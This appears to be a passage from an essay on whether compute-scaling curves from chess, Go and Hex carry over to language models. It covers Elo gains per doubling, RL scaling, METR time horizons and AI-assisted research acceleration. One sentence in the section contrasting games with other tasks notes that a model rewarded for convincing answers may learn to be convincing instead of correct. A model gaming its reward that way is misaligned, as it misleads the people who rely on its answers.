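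Neil Thompson and colleagues compared computing power with performance in chess, Go and three economically important applications. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 more in Go, or about 73 per doubling. Computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in chess performance, and between 49 and 94 percent across the five domains.

The 88 percent does not mean that hardware caused 88 percent of the progress. Suppose faster machines had no effect, but programmers found 50 points' worth of new ideas every year while computers steadily got faster. Strength and compute would still rise together, and compute would seem to explain nearly all the variation in strength. Neil Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use more compute. The figure is useful for predicting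 progress if compute and algorithms both keep improving as before. The tests with old programs are a better guide to how much a faster machine would help the same program, and they show a smaller effect. Regan cites a contest in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a program from ten years earlier running on hardware 50 times as fast.

### Why errors grow

A small error in the slope of a curve has little effect on forecasts close to the data, but the effect grows with every further ply. If the Deep Thought team had known the gain per ply only to within 50 points either way, their forecast for a machine as fast as Deep Blue, which would search 3.1 plies deeper than Deep Thought, would have been uncertain by about 155 points either way. For a machine a million times as fast as Deep Thought, searching 7.7 plies deeper, the uncertainty would have been 385 points.

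Uncertainty about a limit adds to this, and so does uncertainty about the shape of the curve. Laskos fitted two curves to the same noisy results on the gain from each extra ply. One falls towards zero and the other levels off at around 100 points. They fitted almost equally well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.91:

| Depth | Gain per ply, first curve | Gain per ply, second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 plies | 123 | 123 |
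| 20 plies | 81 | 109 |
| 40 plies | 52 | 104 |
| 80 plies | 30 | 102 |

Nobody could choose between the curves at 8 plies, but at 80 plies they differ by a factor of more than three. Laskos found the first curve "a little more plausible" and asked for more games.

A margin of error calculated from old data holds only if the curve itself stays the same. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that a change in a network's training method or data can replace the curve with a different one. Go went through such a change when programs switched from playouts to neural networks. Grace's figure of one stone a year summarized three decades of steady progress, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than three years after she published it.

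A forecast with a date also depends on how fast computing power will grow. The Deep Thought team expected a speed-up of more than 1,000-fold by 1992 but had achieved 267-fold by 1997. Hsu's plan for Go counted on another 100-fold gain from ten years of better chips. Neil Thompson and colleagues warn that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is coming to an end.

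If compute grows more slowly, progress slows even if the return on each doubling stays the same. At 242 rating points for every tenfold increase, a gain of 50 points a year takes 61 percent more compute each year. If compute grew by only 20 percent a year, the gain would be 19 points a year. That would look like the start of a plateau on a graph of rating against calendar year, even though the results would still lie on the old line when plotted against compute.

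## Whether results from games carry over to other AI

The forecasts for chess and Go were about games that people had already measured. Using a curve from Hex or Go as a guide to language models is a larger extrapolation, because language models are a different kind of program and do different work. Researchers disagree about how much of the curve still applies.

### The case for carrying over

The best-known argument that results from games carry over to other AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from the results of its own attempts. It argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers tend to plan as if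 they will always have today's computers. On that assumption, building in human expertise looks like the quickest way to improve a program, but search or learning on a much faster computer eventually does better.

Chess was one of Sutton's main examples. He wrote that most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and that they looked on with dismay when deep search beat Kasparov in 1997. He saw the same pattern in Go and, outside games, in speech recognition and computer vision.

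Sutton's claim is about which methods win in the long run. It includes no rate of improvement, date or upper limit, so nobody can calculate a forecast from it. Chess is also an imperfect example, because Deep Blue's team prioritized chess knowledge over speed before the match it won.

Jones's Hex experiments supply some of the missing numbers, because results on small boards predicted both the slope of the curve on larger boards and the point where it would end. If this is due to how neural networks learn rather than something peculiar to Hex, cheap experiments could forecast the performance of many kinds of expensive AI systems. Developers of language models already do something similar by tracking *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities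 for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use this measure to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage.

Search in games also resembles how *reasoning models* work. These language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and can try an approach, notice a problem and start again. Letting them write more takes more compute each time they are run, as does letting a chess program search for longer. In Hex, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. Companies that run language models face a similar trade-off between training and compute at the time of use.

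A Hex program, however, looks ahead using the exact rules, while a language model can only predict consequences from what it has learned, unless it has a tool to check them. The language model is therefore more like MuZero, which searched using a learned model and gained almost nothing on Atari games beyond about 100 simulations per move.

### What games have and most tasks lack

The AI researcher François Chollet took the opposing view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that with unlimited training data, developers can reach any level of skill at a single task, so high skill at that task is little evidence of how a system will handle tasks it was not trained on.

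It is unusually easy to turn computing power into skill at games. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the result of any move perfectly and with very little computation. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, while a company testing a new drug may wait years for one result. Self-play also provides an opponent that improves at the same rate as the program, so practice never becomes much too easy or much too hard. Finally, the rules of a game determine who won, whereas a language model rewarded for answers that people find convincing may learn to be convincing instead of correct.

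A supporter of Sutton could accept all this and still expect more compute to help elsewhere. The objection is stronger against expecting it to help at the same rate as in games. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares these rates by how far a tenfold increase in compute moves an AI system through the range of human ability, in standard deviations. (One standard deviation takes a median player to about the 84th percentile.) AlphaGo Zero's training curve suggests a gain of two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase, but language models seem to gain only about one. GPT-4, for instance, scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for humans, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the compute.

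These are rough guesses. The Go figure comes from eyeballing the curve of a single training run, which used its compute inefficiently in the later stages. The post also suggests that the gain in Go might be closer to one standard deviation if the program could not search during play, so search may explain much of the difference. Still, anyone who had applied the Go slope to language models would probably have overestimated the progress from a given increase in compute by a factor of two to four.

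### Faster compute growth as bad news

A third view is that compute drives progress, but that its rapid growth is a reason for more pessimism about future progress. In 2018 OpenAI reported in "AI and Compute" that the compute used by the largest machine-learning projects had been doubling about every three months. Many readers took this as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the opposite reading is just as natural. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, each unit of it had contributed less to progress than they had assumed.

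Suppose a field advanced by 120 points in six years. If compute doubled every two years, there were three doublings, and each added 40 points. If it doubled every three months, there were 24, and each added 5 points. Progress was 20 points a year in both cases, and will stay at 20 as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. But if compute had been doubling every three months and slowed to doubling every two years, progress would fall to 2.5 points a year, while someone who had assumed 40 points per doubling would still expect 20.

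Garfinkel also thought such rapid growth could not last, so he expected progress to slow "pretty soon", barring major changes. He noted that people usually treat rising research inputs as a bad sign in other fields. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research while discovering new drugs at a steady rate.

Garfinkel's arithmetic is right, but the slowdown had not come by late 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, the kind of major change he had allowed for. Chess and Go programs had also got past the limits of one method by switching to another, so a forecast that assumes today's method will stay in use needs an argument for that assumption too.

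### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning is now a second stage of training for language models. A model attempts many problems, and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. This resembles AlphaZero's training, except that people usually prepare the problems in advance, so the problems don't get harder as the model improves.

The most careful study of how this stage responds to compute is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues. Over more than 400,000 hours of processor time, they found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

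share solved = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is compute, R is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. When R is zero and A is 100 percent, this is the same formula as the one for a program's win rate against a fixed opponent when the program's strength grows as C^B. The S-curve could therefore appear even if the model's underlying strength were growing steadily. Only a ceiling below 100 percent suggests that something else is limiting the model.

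To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. The results followed the forecast closely, but the forecast covered only one doubling of processor-hours, about as short a range as in the NetHack extrapolations.

The fitted ceilings also moved when the researchers changed the method. Calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings. These ceilings are limits of the method used, like the plateaus of Jones's smaller networks.

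The philosopher Toby Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He studied two charts of accuracy on a mathematics competition that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from roughly 33 to 66 percent, while a hundred times more reasoning per question raised it from roughly 20 to 80 percent. He estimated that reinforcement learning would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning. He also noted that developers could expand reinforcement learning so quickly because it had started as a tiny share of their compute, and that further increases would soon add substantially to the total.

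If we treat the competition as a fixed opponent, we can measure these gains in Elo points, as in the games. Going from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of success by 16, a gain of 482 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling of reasoning. Going from 33 to 66 percent multiplies the odds by about four, or 36 points per doubling of training. In the games, each doubling of training gained 66 points in Connect Four and 150 in Hex. The comparison is loose, because most questions in a competition are too easy or too hard for the result to be in doubt, which makes the gain per doubling look smaller. But it fits the suspicion that games exaggerate the returns to training.

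Data OpenAI published in November 2026 show how much the later stages of training have mattered. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability, while the reasoning model o3 scored 149.

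Progress in those years would have looked close to a plateau to anybody who judged it by pretraining loss alone. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI used a small amount of test data and, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, changed how its models split text into pieces.

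This evidence does not refute Ord's estimate of the slope, since the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 does not separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. But it weakens any forecast of a general slowdown based on that slope, because pretraining began to improve again just when reinforcement learning was supposed to run out of gains that required little compute.

### Time horizons and the growth of compute

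A *time horizon* measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled human, usually by paying people to do it. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

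The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

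METR's time horizon works much like an Elo rating, with tasks as the opponents and the time humans need as the measure of each task's difficulty. Like Elo, it has no upper limit, but METR can measure it only with tasks that are long enough. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that humans had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more.

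The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Among models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days with the January 2026 task set and every 165 days with the older one. It doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, and about every seven months over the whole period from 2019.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than those taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those years therefore came from how little the tasks in that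 range differed in difficulty.

Other possible errors matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that ties this growth to compute. They start from *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the algorithms use it. If the horizon is a power law in effective compute, then

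growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where γ is a constant. They then assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that experiments depend on compute, so algorithmic efficiency also grows in proportion to compute. It follows that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves as well.

The researchers tested the power law on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. The horizon rose roughly as a power law over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, with an exponent γ of about 0.45, so ten times more compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The curve levelled off slightly at the highest compute. This may be because the Llama models all trained on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size changed along the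 curve. Correcting for this improved the fit, but the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast combines this model with OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI models would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A year later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues had noticed that OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as its models' horizons until 2025. If that relationship still held,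 that compute would have to be growing about tenfold a year. Total compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. One company's research compute can grow faster than the total, but it would have to grow far faster to increase tenfold in a year.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the predicted delays begin with a future slowdown in compute. But the model was also supposed to describe the years before the slowdown, and horizons no longer seem to track compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged the assumption most likely to fail, which is that AI systems do not speed up the search for better algorithms. If they are now doing so, a slowdown in compute would probably delay progress by less than the paper calculated, though nobody has measured how much less.

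Even short-term forecasts of the horizon have been hard to judge. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Two months later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The 95 percent range for that estimate was 5 to 66 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to her original forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show whether that forecast was right.

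### Progress that compute alone does not explain

Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models is a more serious problem for forecasts based on compute alone. In December 2026 he wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

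Whitfill and colleagues estimate that language model algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer that kept its training compute constant for three years would end up with the equivalent of 43 times as much, but a forecast based only on training compute would show no progress. In chess, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match the version released eight years later, an improvement of about 54 percent a year. A forecaster extrapolating from chess would therefore expect better methods to matter much less than they have in language models.

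The mistaken estimates of training compute also distort the curves. If a model used less compute than people believed, its point on the graph lies too far to the right and the return on compute looks too small, which is the reverse of Garfinkel's argument.

Researchers still need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A forecast based on a company's total research compute, like that of Whitfill and colleagues, is therefore more defensible than one based on the size of its largest training run.

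Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure separately from compute, as it was in chess. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new algorithms in a run of only 10^25 operations, the 2025 algorithms could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5 times. The smaller figure is the right one for predicting progress if compute stops growing.

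Progress has recently sped up further, and the cause is in dispute. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

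The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the speed-up is a single gain from a change of method and gives no reason to expect another.

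OpenAI's pretraining loss is some evidence against extending this explanation to the whole industry. The loss has fallen faster since February 2026. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so the faster fall must come from something else, such as larger runs, better data or better pretraining algorithms. The loss doesn't show whether AI assistants were responsible, and it gives little evidence about Anthropic.

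### When a game curve is a fair guide

Game curves are most likely to carry over to tasks that share the features that make games easy to learn:

| Feature | Go | Computer-checked proofs | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, reliable test of success | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Exact way to try out a step | Yes | Yes | No, experiments take time and compute |
| Endless practice of suitable difficulty | Yes, from self-play | Partly | No |
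| Established scale of strength | Elo rating | None | None |

The last row is a problem for AI in general. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, so a graph cannot show whether progress in AI as a whole is speeding up or stalling. Elo points do have a fixed meaning, which is one reason researchers can compare slopes in games.

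Mathematics resembles a game when programs write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. The checker accepts or rejects each step by exact rules, so a program can search through possible steps much as AlphaZero searches through moves, and it cannot get a false proof accepted by writing persuasively. It is reasonable to expect the same general pattern as in games, with steady gains each time compute is multiplied and plateaus that a larger network or a better method can pass.

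The slope is less likely to carry over, since it differed by more than a factor of two even between Hex and Connect Four. Theorem proving also lacks an opponent that improves at the same pace as the program. A program can invent unlimited statements to prove, but many will be trivial or far too hard, so researchers need a way to choose useful ones. And there is no equivalent of MoHex for checking whether a prover has reached perfection when its curve goes flat.

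In open-ended research, a program may get no feedback for months on whether it chose a good question, and experts may disagree even then. METR's November 2026 tests included some work of this kind. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's researchers considered none of these useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they usually matched or beat skilled humans on coding and optimisation.

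Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would only delay a forecast, by about a year and a half for a factor of 33 if horizons double every 3.6 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, which would lengthen the delay over time. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though from very different starting points.

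Games are a better guide to some kinds of AI research than to others. Making a training program run faster has a clear score and allows thousands of attempts, so results from games should be a fair guide to how much extra compute will help. Curves from Hex, Go or chess don't show how much it would help with choosing which research direction should get the next year's compute, because that task has no clear score and doesn't allow thousands of attempts.
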